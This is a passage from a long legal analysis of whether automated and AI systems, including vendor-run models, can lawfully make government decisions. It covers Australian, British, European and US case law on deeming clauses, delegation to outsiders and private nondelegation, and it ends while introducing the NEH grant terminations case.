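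The officer spoke to Pintarich and his accountant, then entered some details into what he called a "template bulk issue letter". A computer generated the letter, and another office posted it under the Deputy Commissioner's name. The officer had not read the letter. The tax office agreed in it to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, including interest, by the end of January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

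The officer had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. The officer also believed, wrongly, that he lacked authority to cancel more than $75,000. The office later told Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the 2016 decision was ultra vires because the office had already used up its power in the 2014 letter. Both sides agreed that he would be right if the letter recorded a decision.

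All three appeal judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was the outward act, but neither the officer nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest.

The majority took this two-part test from an asylum case. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to staff, and further submissions arrived later the same day. The court had to decide whether he could still change his decision. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, so the outcome did not depend on the remark about a mental process.

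Justice Kerr, dissenting, suggested that the requirement of human thought might be becoming "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the outward act as a decision. A letter about a tax debt from an authorised tax officer would pass that test, whereas a tax demand from a dog catcher would not. Kerr pointed out that a court order that misstates what the judge intended still binds people until someone corrects it. If the officer had dictated a letter and signed a faulty typed version without checking it, he could not have disowned it either.

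Oddly, the tax office was not bound by its letter because it proved what its officer had been thinking, which neither Pintarich nor his bank could know. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and might leave people unsure whether to rely on official letters, but thought the situation "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr was sceptical, and the evidence supports him, since the officer testified that there were "hundreds of template letters around".

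Still, lawyers should be careful how far they rely on the case. It arose from an officer's mistake with a form letter, not from a request for a machine to decide anything. The majority described its test as a general statement that might not suit every issue. It distinguished cases about whether a person has a "decision" to appeal against, where courts had found that a decision existed without any conscious thought. The tax office also chose not to argue that the letter was an invalid decision, an argument that might have succeeded without the court ruling on whether a decision requires thought. Pintarich raised contract and estoppel, the rule that holds people to representations on which others have relied, too late for the court to consider them, so the next person who receives such a letter may do better by raising them earlier.

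Kerr's test seems to protect the warehouse worker better than the majority's, because he does not have to find out what an official was thinking. Under the majority's test, if the caseworker pressed the button without thinking, the refusal was no decision, and the Commissioner must still make one. But an approval produced the same way would also be no decision, and the agency could ask for the money back a year later. After a refusal, the agency might even argue that he has nothing to appeal against, although the majority's caveat gives him an answer to that. Under Kerr's test, the refusal would count as a decision, and he could challenge it as a bad one.

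### Why the Carltona principle may not cover a machine

British government lawyers could also treat the program as part of the minister's department. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an official requisitioned a food factory during the war, and the company objected that the people named in the regulations had never considered the matter. Lord Greene, the presiding judge, rejected the objection. He reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to attend to personally, so an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. The minister must answer to Parliament for that decision, and for giving an important matter to an official who is too junior.

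Both of Lord Greene's reasons could extend to software. A minister responsible for millions of claims is even less able to read them all than a wartime minister was, and she can answer to Parliament for a program just as she can for a clerk. British courts also treat an Act as "always speaking", meaning that they may apply its words to later developments. Sales mentions that doctrine when he discusses which factors an automated system must take into account, and a government lawyer could use it here too.

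However, the principle is about people who work under a minister. An official has duties of her own, and she can stop and take a strange file to somebody senior. Lord Greene assumed that one could ask whether an official was experienced enough for the job. It is hard to say what that question means for a classifier, unless it is about testing. Sales thinks there may be little difficulty when an official actively decides each case with the system's help, since she is then an ordinary human decision-maker. He thinks the nature of the decision-making may have changed once no human takes part in individual cases. A court would then have to settle whether the output is legally a "decision" at all.

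*Carltona* also has limits unrelated to machines. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that Parliament had intended the Secretary of State to exercise a power to detain people without trial personally, so a more junior minister could not use it. The principle also applies mainly to central government, because local councils usually need a statutory power to delegate decisions to their own staff.

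Parliament's drafting suggests that it did not take *Carltona* to cover computers. A 1998 Act allows the Secretary of State's benefit decisions to be made "not only" by an officer acting under his authority "but also" by a computer. If a computer already counted as part of the department, the reference to computers would have been unnecessary. This is not conclusive, because Parliament sometimes legislates just to remove doubt. But a minister who fully automates discretionary decisions, relying only on *Carltona*, takes a considerable legal risk.

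### Clauses that make the computer's decision the minister's

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 gives one of the clearest legislative answers to this question. It allows a benefit decision to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section does not distinguish between fixed rules and trained models, and it makes no exception for discretionary decisions. On its wording, the Department for Work and Pensions could let a language model decide whether a claimant's bad back prevents them from working, although Parliament is unlikely to have foreseen that in 1998.

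Daly stresses that an agency with statutory authority to automate must still obey the rest of administrative law, including the rules on fairness and relevant factors. Section 2 removes only the objection that a computer made the decision, so the decision can still be unlawful on other grounds. The section covers only social security and war pensions, so a visa officer or a planning inspector cannot use it.

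Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions "under the Minister's control", and the minister "is taken to have" made whatever decision the program produces. This is a deeming clause, meaning that the law treats something as true whether or not it is. The clause avoids most of the *Pintarich* problem, because nobody has to look for a mental process if the statute treats the program's output as the minister's decision. A companion section lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not working correctly.

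Australia had 46 of these clauses by 2024, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. They criticised Parliament for adding the clauses piecemeal, often without safeguards. The federal Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation, and that the statute must identify, by position or title, the person ultimately responsible for the decision. The office also warns that parliamentary committees will look for automated discretion and for systems that apply fixed criteria where each case needs judgment on its merits.

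An ordinary deeming clause settles who made a decision. But many powers depend on the minister being satisfied of something, and it is less clear that she also counts as satisfied under the clause. Australia's newest clause, which is meant to resolve this, applies to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Australian Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the new section 59B lets the scheme's chief executive arrange for computer programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. The law then treats the program's action "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own.

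A computer that forms a state of mind sounds like science fiction, but the mechanism is modest:

1. The chief executive arranges in writing for a program to act under a provision that the Act, or a minister's instrument, has opened to automation.
2. For any matter of judgement, she publishes a procedure that lists particular circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each.
3. She must be satisfied that a program can identify those circumstances objectively.
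4. The program decides the cases on the list, and every other case goes to a human being.

In the memorandum's example, the program can approve a claim for a piece of equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. The chief executive may replace any output she thinks is not "correct or preferable", and may backdate the replacement to the day of the original.

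The chief executive exercises the discretion when she writes the list, and the program only matches cases to it. This puts the tool view into legislation, and it seems to rule out a trained model that scores people, because a score is not a listed circumstance with a fixed outcome. A model might still do a smaller task, such as recognising what an invoice is for, if the chief executive considers that task objective enough.

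The weak point is the word "always". A claimant may fit a listed circumstance that leads to refusal and also have an unusual need that nobody thought to list. A human official with discretion would have to consider that need, but the program will refuse the claim. The claimant can seek review if the Act makes that kind of decision reviewable, or hope that the chief executive steps in.

Brennan and colleagues criticised the clause in May 2026, when the bill was before a Senate committee. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised automated discretion. They objected that the bill did not require ordinary staff to oversee the results and that Parliament could not veto the published procedure. They also expected a bottleneck, because only the chief executive personally could substitute a decision. They would have allowed automated discretion only where it clearly benefits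 the person. The memorandum's equipment example would pass that test, but the clause also allows the list to include circumstances that lead to refusal.

The critics did not persuade the government to change what the bill said about automation. None of the changes that the government agreed to in the Senate in August concerns automation, according to the summary in the Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). The bill passed that month, as Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?*, whose title refers to Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme.

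Canada uses both legislation and administrative guidance. Its immigration statute has an enabling clause, and a federal directive grades automated systems by their likely effect on people. According to Daly, the directive requires no human involvement in low-impact decisions but requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases. He notes that the directive does not address subdelegation and carries no sanctions, so it guides officials but gives them no new power.

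### Germany, France and Italy

European Union data protection law starts instead from a right of the individual. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Daly points out that a member state may pass a law authorising such decisions if the law includes suitable safeguards. Whether software can make an official decision therefore depends largely on national law, and three large member states have answered the question differently.

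Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has *Ermessen* when it can choose what to do once the facts are established, and *Beurteilungsspielraum* when the courts leave it to judge whether a broad term applies. Software that applies fixed rules fits this section easily. The section does not mention trained models, but it limits them to questions that have one legally correct answer, and the authority's decision is legally wrong whenever the model gives a different one.

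The exclusion is narrower than it looks, because a vague statutory term does not by itself give the authority a margin of assessment. German courts normally decide for themselves what such a term means and whether it applies. An authority might therefore be allowed to automate the test "prevents substantial work", although most people would say that it calls for judgment. Social benefits come under a separate, looser provision anyway, which allows full automation unless the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it. Authorities that automate must also consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic process would miss.

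The French rule comes from the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect. In decision 2018-765 DC, it considered a law that widened the government's power to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The senators who challenged the law argued that the executive would be abandoning its rule-making power to algorithms that set their own rules, which in American terms is a nondelegation argument. The Council upheld the law because the authority responsible for the system must define the rules and criteria in advance.

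It attached the condition that the authority must keep control of the system and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled his case. The authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Under the same law, the authority may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it has to keep secret, or on one that processes sensitive data such as health records. An official who hears an administrative appeal may not rely solely on the algorithm either.

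The French rule is not quite a ban on machine learning, though people often summarise it as one. Most trained models do not change while in use. Developers release updates as new versions, and an authority could validate each one. The duty to explain is probably the greater obstacle. An authority can report that a claimant scored 0.83 against a cut-off of 0.80, but it must also explain in detail how his circumstances produced that score, and for many models nobody can do that reliably. The rule does not exclude discretion as such, but its test is whether officials set the criteria beforehand, which leaves little room for a system that weighs each case afresh.

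Italy's rules came from judges. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. It sent some to distant provinces despite their good rankings and stated preferences, and they could not find out why. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that such an algorithm is in substance a legal rule expressed in mathematics. The people affected must be able to know the rule, and judges must be able to review it fully. The court added that officials cannot entrust discretion to software and must exercise it when they design the system. The NDIS clause rests on much the same theory.

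In December 2019 the same court went further, seeing no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, but it was stricter about human involvement. It required that people be able to know and understand the algorithm, that it not discriminate, and that it not be the only basis of the decision. Someone in the process must be able to check the output and confirm or reject it. Similarly, an Italian AI statute of 2025 lets public bodies use AI to support their decisions, but a person keeps the power to decide and the sole responsibility.

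The table shows what each rule seems to permit when no human considers the individual case. The entries for trained models are mostly inferences, because only the French and Italian rules were made with anything like them in mind.

| Rule | Fixed rules | Trained models | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Social Security Act 1998, s 2 | Yes, for benefits | Not excluded | Not excluded, but general limits on discretion apply |
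| Australia, Migration Act, s 495A | Yes | Not excluded | Not excluded, but doubtful where the minister must be "satisfied" |
| Australia, NDIS clause of 2026 | Yes | Probably not as the decider | Yes, if reduced to a published list of outcomes |
| Germany, s 35a | Yes, if another law permits | Only where one answer is legally correct | No |
| France, decision 2018-765 DC | Yes, if explained on request | Only if the authority validates and can explain them | Only under criteria set in advance |
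| Italy, rulings of 2019 | No, if the output is the only basis | No, if the output is the only basis | Permitted with a human check |

None of these systems simply gives a machine open-ended discretion. The British and Australian clauses come closest in their wording because they don't mention discretion, and that omission is likely to lead to litigation. American law has no general statute on whether software can make an official decision. Courts there would probably interpret the particular statute and apply the rules on subdelegation, which they have developed in disputes about people and organisations.

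### Where reform stands in late 2026

Australia is still working towards a general law. In 2023 a public inquiry into the automated debt scheme recommended a consistent legal framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Parliament therefore passed the NDIS clause, with its express power to automate discretion, before there were general rules that might have governed it.

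On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney tried to speed up reform by introducing a bill for a mandatory framework, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the federal privacy act must start disclosing in their privacy policies any software that makes, or largely determines, decisions with serious effects on individuals. This will help people discover that software was involved in a decision, but it doesn't give any agency the power to use that software.

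England and Wales are at an earlier stage. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform there, included automated decision-making by public bodies in the programme it announced in September 2025. Its projects usually take several years from consultation to final report, and governments do not always act on its recommendations. Sales thinks Parliament is best placed to guide officials but doubts that it will find the time, so for now he expects judges to work out the limits case by case from established principles.

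## Whether an agency may pass the power to an outside body or a contractor's system

The program that refused the warehouse worker's claim belongs to a software company that the benefits statute never mentions. Even if the law lets software decide claims, the Commissioner of Benefits may have no authority to give that company any of her power. Under American law, when a statute gives a decision to a named official, courts presume that she may not hand it to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it. The Constitution also forbids the government to give private parties unsupervised public power, and Congress cannot waive that limit. An agency can comply with one of these rules and still break the other.

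### The presumption against outsiders

The leading case on the statutory rule is *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC*, a dispute about telephone switches decided by the D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court. In 1996 Congress required the established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors. It told "the Commission", meaning the FCC, to determine which parts, considering whether competitors would be "impaired" without them. The FCC found that competitors everywhere were impaired without the switches that serve homes and small businesses. But conditions varied considerably between local markets, and the D.C. Circuit had already rejected an earlier FCC rule for ignoring such variation, so the FCC let state utility commissions depart from the national finding.

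The states could define the relevant market almost however they liked and then decide whether competitors in it needed the switches. A company that lost could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to answer by any date, or at all.

The court held the arrangement unlawful. A federal official may pass a decision to a subordinate unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but may pass it to an outsider only with affirmative evidence that Congress authorised this. Judge Stephen Williams reasoned mainly that the agency is clearly responsible when a subordinate decides but less clearly so when an outsider does, and that an outsider may have its own goals and depart from what Congress wanted.

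The FCC argued that Congress had not forbidden it to delegate to the states. Williams replied that an agency does not gain a power just because Congress failed to rule it out. He found the statute unambiguous, so he did not defer to the FCC's reading, and the ruling therefore survives *Loper Bright*.

Under this rule the Commissioner can presumably let her caseworkers decide claims, but she needs a basis in the statute to let a company decide them. A general power to buy services probably would not be enough, since agencies buy many services without giving the supplier any power to decide.

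The D.C. Circuit described three lawful ways for agencies to involve outsiders. In the first, an agency with broad power to grant permission may require an outsider's approval, if that condition is reasonably connected to the agency's own decision. For example, the superintendent of the Fire Island National Seashore could refuse a vehicle permit to anyone who lacked one from the neighbouring town. A vendor's score fits this model badly because the software company has no independent role in approving claimants like the town's stake in local traffic. The FCC lost on this point because it had let the states decide almost the whole statutory question, which is much more than adding a condition.

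An agency may also use outsiders to gather facts. A federal agency could lawfully hire a contractor to survey residential treatment centres because it kept the final decision on certifying them. A program that pulls dates and diagnoses out of medical reports does similar work. A program that returns "not eligible" goes further because it applies the legal test to the claimant. The FCC tried to describe the states' work as fact-finding, but the court did not accept that description.

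Finally, an agency may take advice. The D.C. Control Board, which then oversaw much of the capital's government, could not give a private board of trustees power over the city's schools, but it could have asked the trustees for recommendations. The agency must make the final decision itself and may not "rubber-stamp" the adviser's choice. An unlawful handover remains unlawful even if the agency vaguely claims to have the last word.

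### Stephenson on the weak points

Stephenson (2021), a Harvard law professor who clerked for Williams the year of the decision, discusses it in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*. He admires how it brought order to confused case law but doubts that all the earlier cases fit its categories.

In *Tabor*, a 1977 case, a federal board certified pension actuaries who had passed either its own exam or one set by a private actuarial society. The court upheld this because the board supervised the whole process, although it neither designed nor reviewed the private exams. Stephenson points out that the same could be said of the FCC's supervision of the states. In *Batterton v. Francis*, the Supreme Court upheld a federal regulation that let states decide whether fathers out of work because of a strike counted as "unemployed" for a benefit programme. Williams never mentioned *Batterton*,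 probably because none of the parties had cited it.

Stephenson suggests that statutory wording may explain the different results. The telecommunications statute required the Commission itself to make a determination. The statute in *Batterton* defined unemployment as "determined in accordance with standards prescribed by the Secretary", which arguably allowed someone else to make the determination. If he is right, a drafter can change the outcome for AI with a few words. A vendor would have very little room under "The Commissioner shall decide each claim", but quite a lot under "claims shall be decided under standards the Commissioner prescribes". Stephenson also acknowledges a drawback of this explanation, which is that if such small differences matter, the categories give agencies less guidance than they seem to.

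He also notes that the court gave almost no weight to expertise. The FCC's main defence was that the states knew their local markets better than it did, and Williams did not address that argument. Vendors will make the same argument, since a software company may know far more about prediction than anyone at the benefits agency, and its model may make fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. Under *U.S. Telecom*, neither fact gives the Commissioner authority to let the company decide.

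Stephenson defends the rule anyway, because he thinks some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting to keep agencies from passing hard choices to someone else too readily. His argument is convincing for choices about whom to pay and how sure the agency should be before refusing payment. It is less convincing for purely technical choices, such as which training software to use, but those are unlikely to count as decisions under the statute.

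Stephenson's most practical criticism is that the opinion does not explain how a court should recognise a rubber stamp. He thinks the FCC could have saved its scheme by asking the states for reports and recommendations, even if it then accepted nearly all of them. The FCC would have made a decision in every case, and anyone who objected could have challenged it. On that view, the rule requires little more from an agency than a signature, provided the person signing actually makes the decision.

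### From coal prices to telephone bills

Congress can overcome the presumption in *U.S. Telecom* by naming an outsider in a statute, but the delegation must still satisfy the Constitution. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a federal statute let the largest coal producers and the miners agree on minimum wages and maximum hours that would bind the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck it down as "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated. The Congressional Research Service traces this limit on delegation to the separation of powers and to the Fifth Amendment's guarantee that nobody loses liberty or property without due process of law.

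Congress rewrote the coal statute, and the Court upheld the new price-setting system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of coal producers now proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The producers were as self-interested as before, but no price bound anyone until the commission had adopted it.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court relied on *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) when it considered the private company that runs the universal service fund. Justice Kagan found that the FCC had general control of the company. The FCC appointed its directors and approved its budget, and the company could not make policy. If a rule was unclear, the company had to ask the FCC what it meant. Anyone who objected to the company's actions could have the FCC consider the matter afresh.

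The FCC also controlled the quarterly charge. The company added up the carriers' own revenue forecasts, which was just arithmetic. Estimating the fund's expenses took more work, but FCC rules already fixed who was eligible and how to calculate the subsidies. The company's figures were non-binding advice to the FCC, which reviewed them, changed them if necessary, and then set and published the charge.

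The challengers objected that the charge was "deemed approved" if the FCC did nothing for fourteen days. Kagan answered that by then the FCC had already reviewed the figures and announced the charge, so the fourteen days gave it only a last chance to change its mind. The challengers also complained that the FCC hardly ever altered the company's numbers. She held that this did not matter because the numbers could not take effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given". A low rate of changes is also hard to interpret. According to former FCC commissioners who addressed the Court, the company showed the agency its projections informally before filing them, and the rules were so detailed that there may have been little to dispute.

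This is in tension with the warning against rubber stamps in *U.S. Telecom*, but the two cases are compatible because they apply different rules. Kagan asked whether a private company held public power in breach of the Constitution, while Williams asked whether an agency had done the job Congress gave it. An official who approves every score within two seconds might satisfy the Constitution without making the decision the statute requires. Government lawyers will probably cite Kagan's sentence in both kinds of case, and some judges may accept it. But her reasoning relied partly on how narrow the company's task was, and deciding whether a back injury prevents substantial work is a much broader task than adding up forecasts.

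In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Justice Jackson joined the majority but questioned whether the private nondelegation doctrine is viable, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment of the same name. No other justice joined her concurrence, so lower courts still have to apply the doctrine.

### The horseracing split

In *Consumers' Research* the agency acted before the private company's figures affected anyone. Appeals courts disagree about cases where the private body acts first. In 2020 Congress authorized a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

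Originally the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the policy. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional. Congress responded the same year by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making power agree that it is valid, and the dispute is now about enforcement.

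The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises, impose fines and sue. By June 2026 its website listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings. In one case its investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance banned two weeks earlier. He had bought it long before then and forgotten about it. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes within the agency system, upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

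*National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), the Fifth Circuit's latest decision, held the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional. Judge Duncan, who wrote the decision, found that the FTC had no control over enforcement until it was over. The FTC cannot stop an investigation, block a subpoena or decide whom to charge. It can review a fine afterwards, but the fine takes effect at once unless someone suspends it, and some people settle before the FTC sees the case. The FTC has no say over the Authority's lawsuits.

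Duncan compared this to a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police department reviewing the tickets later. The club would clearly be enforcing the speed limit. He also contrasted the FTC with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises a private regulator of stockbrokers. The SEC can investigate and sue on its own, take away the private regulator's role, and remove its board members for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over the horseracing Authority.

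The Sixth Circuit, in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), had upheld the same provisions six months earlier. Chief Judge Sutton thought later review was enough because a sanction becomes final only after an administrative law judge and the FTC have had the chance to consider it afresh, and either can suspend it in the meantime. He added that the FTC could use its rule-making power to limit the Authority's investigations. Duncan rejected this argument because Congress had given those powers to the Authority by statute, and an agency cannot reassign them by rule.

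The disagreement comes partly from the kind of lawsuit. The challengers attacked the statute as a whole, so Sutton asked only whether the Authority could ever use its powers lawfully. He gave the example of a jockey filmed whipping a horse too much, where the Authority needs no search or subpoena and the FTC can fully review the penalty. He admitted that the Authority seems to have more independence in enforcement than in rule-making. A veterinarian whose trailer the Authority had searched might therefore do better in his court than Oklahoma did.

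The Eighth Circuit had sided with the Sixth in 2024, over a partial dissent. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three courts' decisions and told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled again when Duncan wrote. The State of Oklahoma (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the Authority's powers are constitutional, and the federal government asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. Both requests were pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

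In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry (2026) argues that the Clause requires directors of a private body with government power to be appointed as federal officers are. The Fifth Circuit had rejected that argument for the horseracing Authority, mainly because the federal government neither created the corporation nor appoints its directors. An ordinary software vendor looks even less like part of the government, so a benefit claimant would do better to rely on the rule against private delegation instead.

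If the Fifth Circuit is right, the timing of official control is also crucial for AI. A vendor's system that stops a disabled man's payments and only then offers him an appeal works like the Authority's fines. A system that holds its recommendation until an official approves it works like the FCC's fund administrator. A benefits agency also has an advantage over the FTC, because the Authority gets its powers from Congress, while the vendor gets whatever power it has from a contract, and the agency can insist on better terms.

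### Four acts in a contractor's model

Suppose the software company trains the benefits model, runs it on its own servers and sends the agency a score for each claim. Somebody has to choose the model's target, set the cut-off, approve updates and decide individual claims. The company could do all of this or hardly any of it, and the legal problems depend on which of these tasks it does.

The company may have chosen the target (what the model learns to predict) before the agency became a customer. If it used a return to a payroll within a year as its proxy for the statutory test, it has in practice settled what the statute means. The states did something similar in *U.S. Telecom* when they defined the relevant market, which the court treated as a crucial part of the decision. The presumption against outsiders therefore applies. The company may still recommend a target, because that is advice,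 and the Commissioner may adopt it once she understands what it leaves out. She cannot understand that if the contract makes the target a trade secret. A sensible contract would copy the FCC's rule for its fund administrator and require the engineers to ask the agency whenever the statute is unclear.

The cut-off, the score above which a claim fails, reflects a policy judgment about which mistakes are worse, so the agency should set it. This is easy to do, since the cut-off may be just a number on a settings page. The risk is that the product arrives with a default of 0.80 and nobody changes it. If 3,000 of the agency's 100,000 claimants a year score between 0.80 and 0.90, the agency would refuse all of them under that default but pay them under a cut-off of 0.90.

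The FCC's silence amounted to approval after fourteen days, but the FCC had already reviewed the figures and published a charge. Here no official has ever considered the default cut-off, so the FCC example is weak support for an agency lawyer who argues that leaving the default alone amounts to approving it. A short signed decision to use 0.80, with reasons, would probably satisfy the constitutional rule even if the Commissioner just followed the vendor's recommendation. It would be better evidence under the statutory rule if she had also looked at what other cut-offs would do.

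An update can undo both of these choices. At a cut-off of 0.90, the warehouse worker gets his benefit with a score of 0.83. If the company then installs a new version that scores the same medical file at 0.91, he is refused without any action by the agency. The constitutional rule matters most here, because the company must work under the agency's "authority and surveillance", and the agency cannot supervise a change it does not know about. If the new version also has a different target, the company has in effect reinterpreted the statute, and the presumption in *U.S. Telecom* applies again.

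An agency that has to accept every update is in much the same position as the FTC was when it could not question the rule on horseshoes. Sutton suggested that the FTC could delay new racing rules until it had time to review them, and a contract can let an agency delay software updates in the same way. The agency would keep the old version until its staff had run the new one on past claims, looked at whose results changed, and approved it. This may be difficult with a large language model that the vendor hosts for many customers, because the vendor may retire old versions on its own schedule, leaving an agency that uses its right to refuse an update without a working system.

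The problem is most direct when the contractor's system decides the case. If the company's server sends the refusal with no agency employee involved, an outsider has arguably made the decision that Congress gave to the Commissioner. The statutory presumption then applies in full, unless a court accepts that the software is only the Commissioner's tool. That argument is much easier to make when her own staff run the model and control its target, cut-off and updates. The refusal also invites a constitutional challenge because it takes effect without any official's approval. An appeal to the agency might be enough for the Sixth Circuit but probably not for the Fifth. Since the claimant would be challenging his own refusal, the government could not answer him with the example of the jockey on film.

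If a caseworker has to approve every refusal, the arrangement looks like *Sunshine Anthracite*, at least on paper. Whether she really decides depends on what she does with the file. Even a careful caseworker cannot undo choices the company made earlier. She sees a score of 0.83, but not that the model is predicting payroll records, and she may not know that last month's version would have given a different number. If the agency keeps the final signature but lets the company control the target, the cut-off and the updates, it keeps the part of the decision that matters least for most claimants.

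### Software without interests

The vendor can reasonably reply that its model differs from the large producers in *Carter Coal*, who could use public power against their competitors. The model does not compete with a disabled warehouse worker and gains nothing by refusing him. Unlike some caseworkers, it also holds no grudges.

The company that makes the model has its own financial interests. If the agency pays it a share of the money saved, the company earns more from every refusal. If the agency pays per completed claim, the company loses money whenever a hard case goes to a human. It may also hope to sell the same model to private disability insurers, who could prefer a strict one. A company that wants its contract renewed also has a reason to play down the errors it finds.

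But the courts have given less weight to interests than this argument assumes. The Harvard Law Review's comment notes that the FCC's fund administrator belongs to an association of carriers, the businesses that pay the charge, but the Supreme Court upheld its role because the FCC was in control. In *U.S. Telecom*, the FCC could not give the decision to state commissions, even though they were public bodies with no commercial stake in the result. An agency therefore could not let a vendor decide claims just because the vendor is neutral, but it might lawfully take advice from a biased vendor if it really made the decisions itself.

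A conflict of interest matters more in a separate due process claim, which needs evidence. The horse owners also argued that the Authority's board members were regulating their own competitors. Duncan rejected that claim because the statute bars people with a financial interest in the horses from the board, and because the owners had offered little besides the members' biographies. A vendor's contract that paid a bonus for each refusal would be far stronger evidence, so a benefit claimant should ask for the contract's payment terms.

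The worry about drift applies even without self-interest. Williams feared that outsiders would follow goals that differ from the statute's. A model trained to predict payroll records applies a different goal from the statute's every time it scores a claim, even though no one at the company wants disabled people to lose their benefits.

### The Meroni rule in Europe

The European Union has a similar limit. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy that offset the higher cost of imported scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had left the scheme to two private-law bodies in Brussels. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use it could strictly review against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy. In a 2014 case,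 the United Kingdom relied on *Meroni* to challenge a regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) in emergencies. The Court upheld the power because the regulation tied it to specific conditions that judges could check, and because ESMA, unlike the Brussels bodies, was a public agency created by the EU legislature. *Meroni* limits EU institutions and does not directly govern a national benefits office. If an EU institution hired a contractor to score applications, the rule would probably let the contractor calculate scores from criteria the institution had fixed, but not choose the target or the cut-off. The 2014 decision would do little to support a wider delegation, since a private contractor would lack ESMA's public status.

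## Who made the decision: the official or the system

A caseworker's signature on a refusal is evidence that a person decided the claim, but courts can still ask who actually chose the outcome. In the fullest example involving AI so far, more than a thousand letters about grants to historians, museums and writers carried the name of an agency head who had not written them.

### The humanities grants

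The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and documentaries. Congress gave the power to award its grants to a chairperson, who must normally wait for the recommendation of a council of mostly private citizens. Expert panels and staff assess each application before the council sees it. NEH rarely terminated a grant after awarding it. An official with about twenty years there could remember only "a couple" of terminations.

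Over a few days in early April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants, worth over $100 million. Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven individual recipients sued. Colleen McMahon, a federal trial judge in New York, ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The case is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

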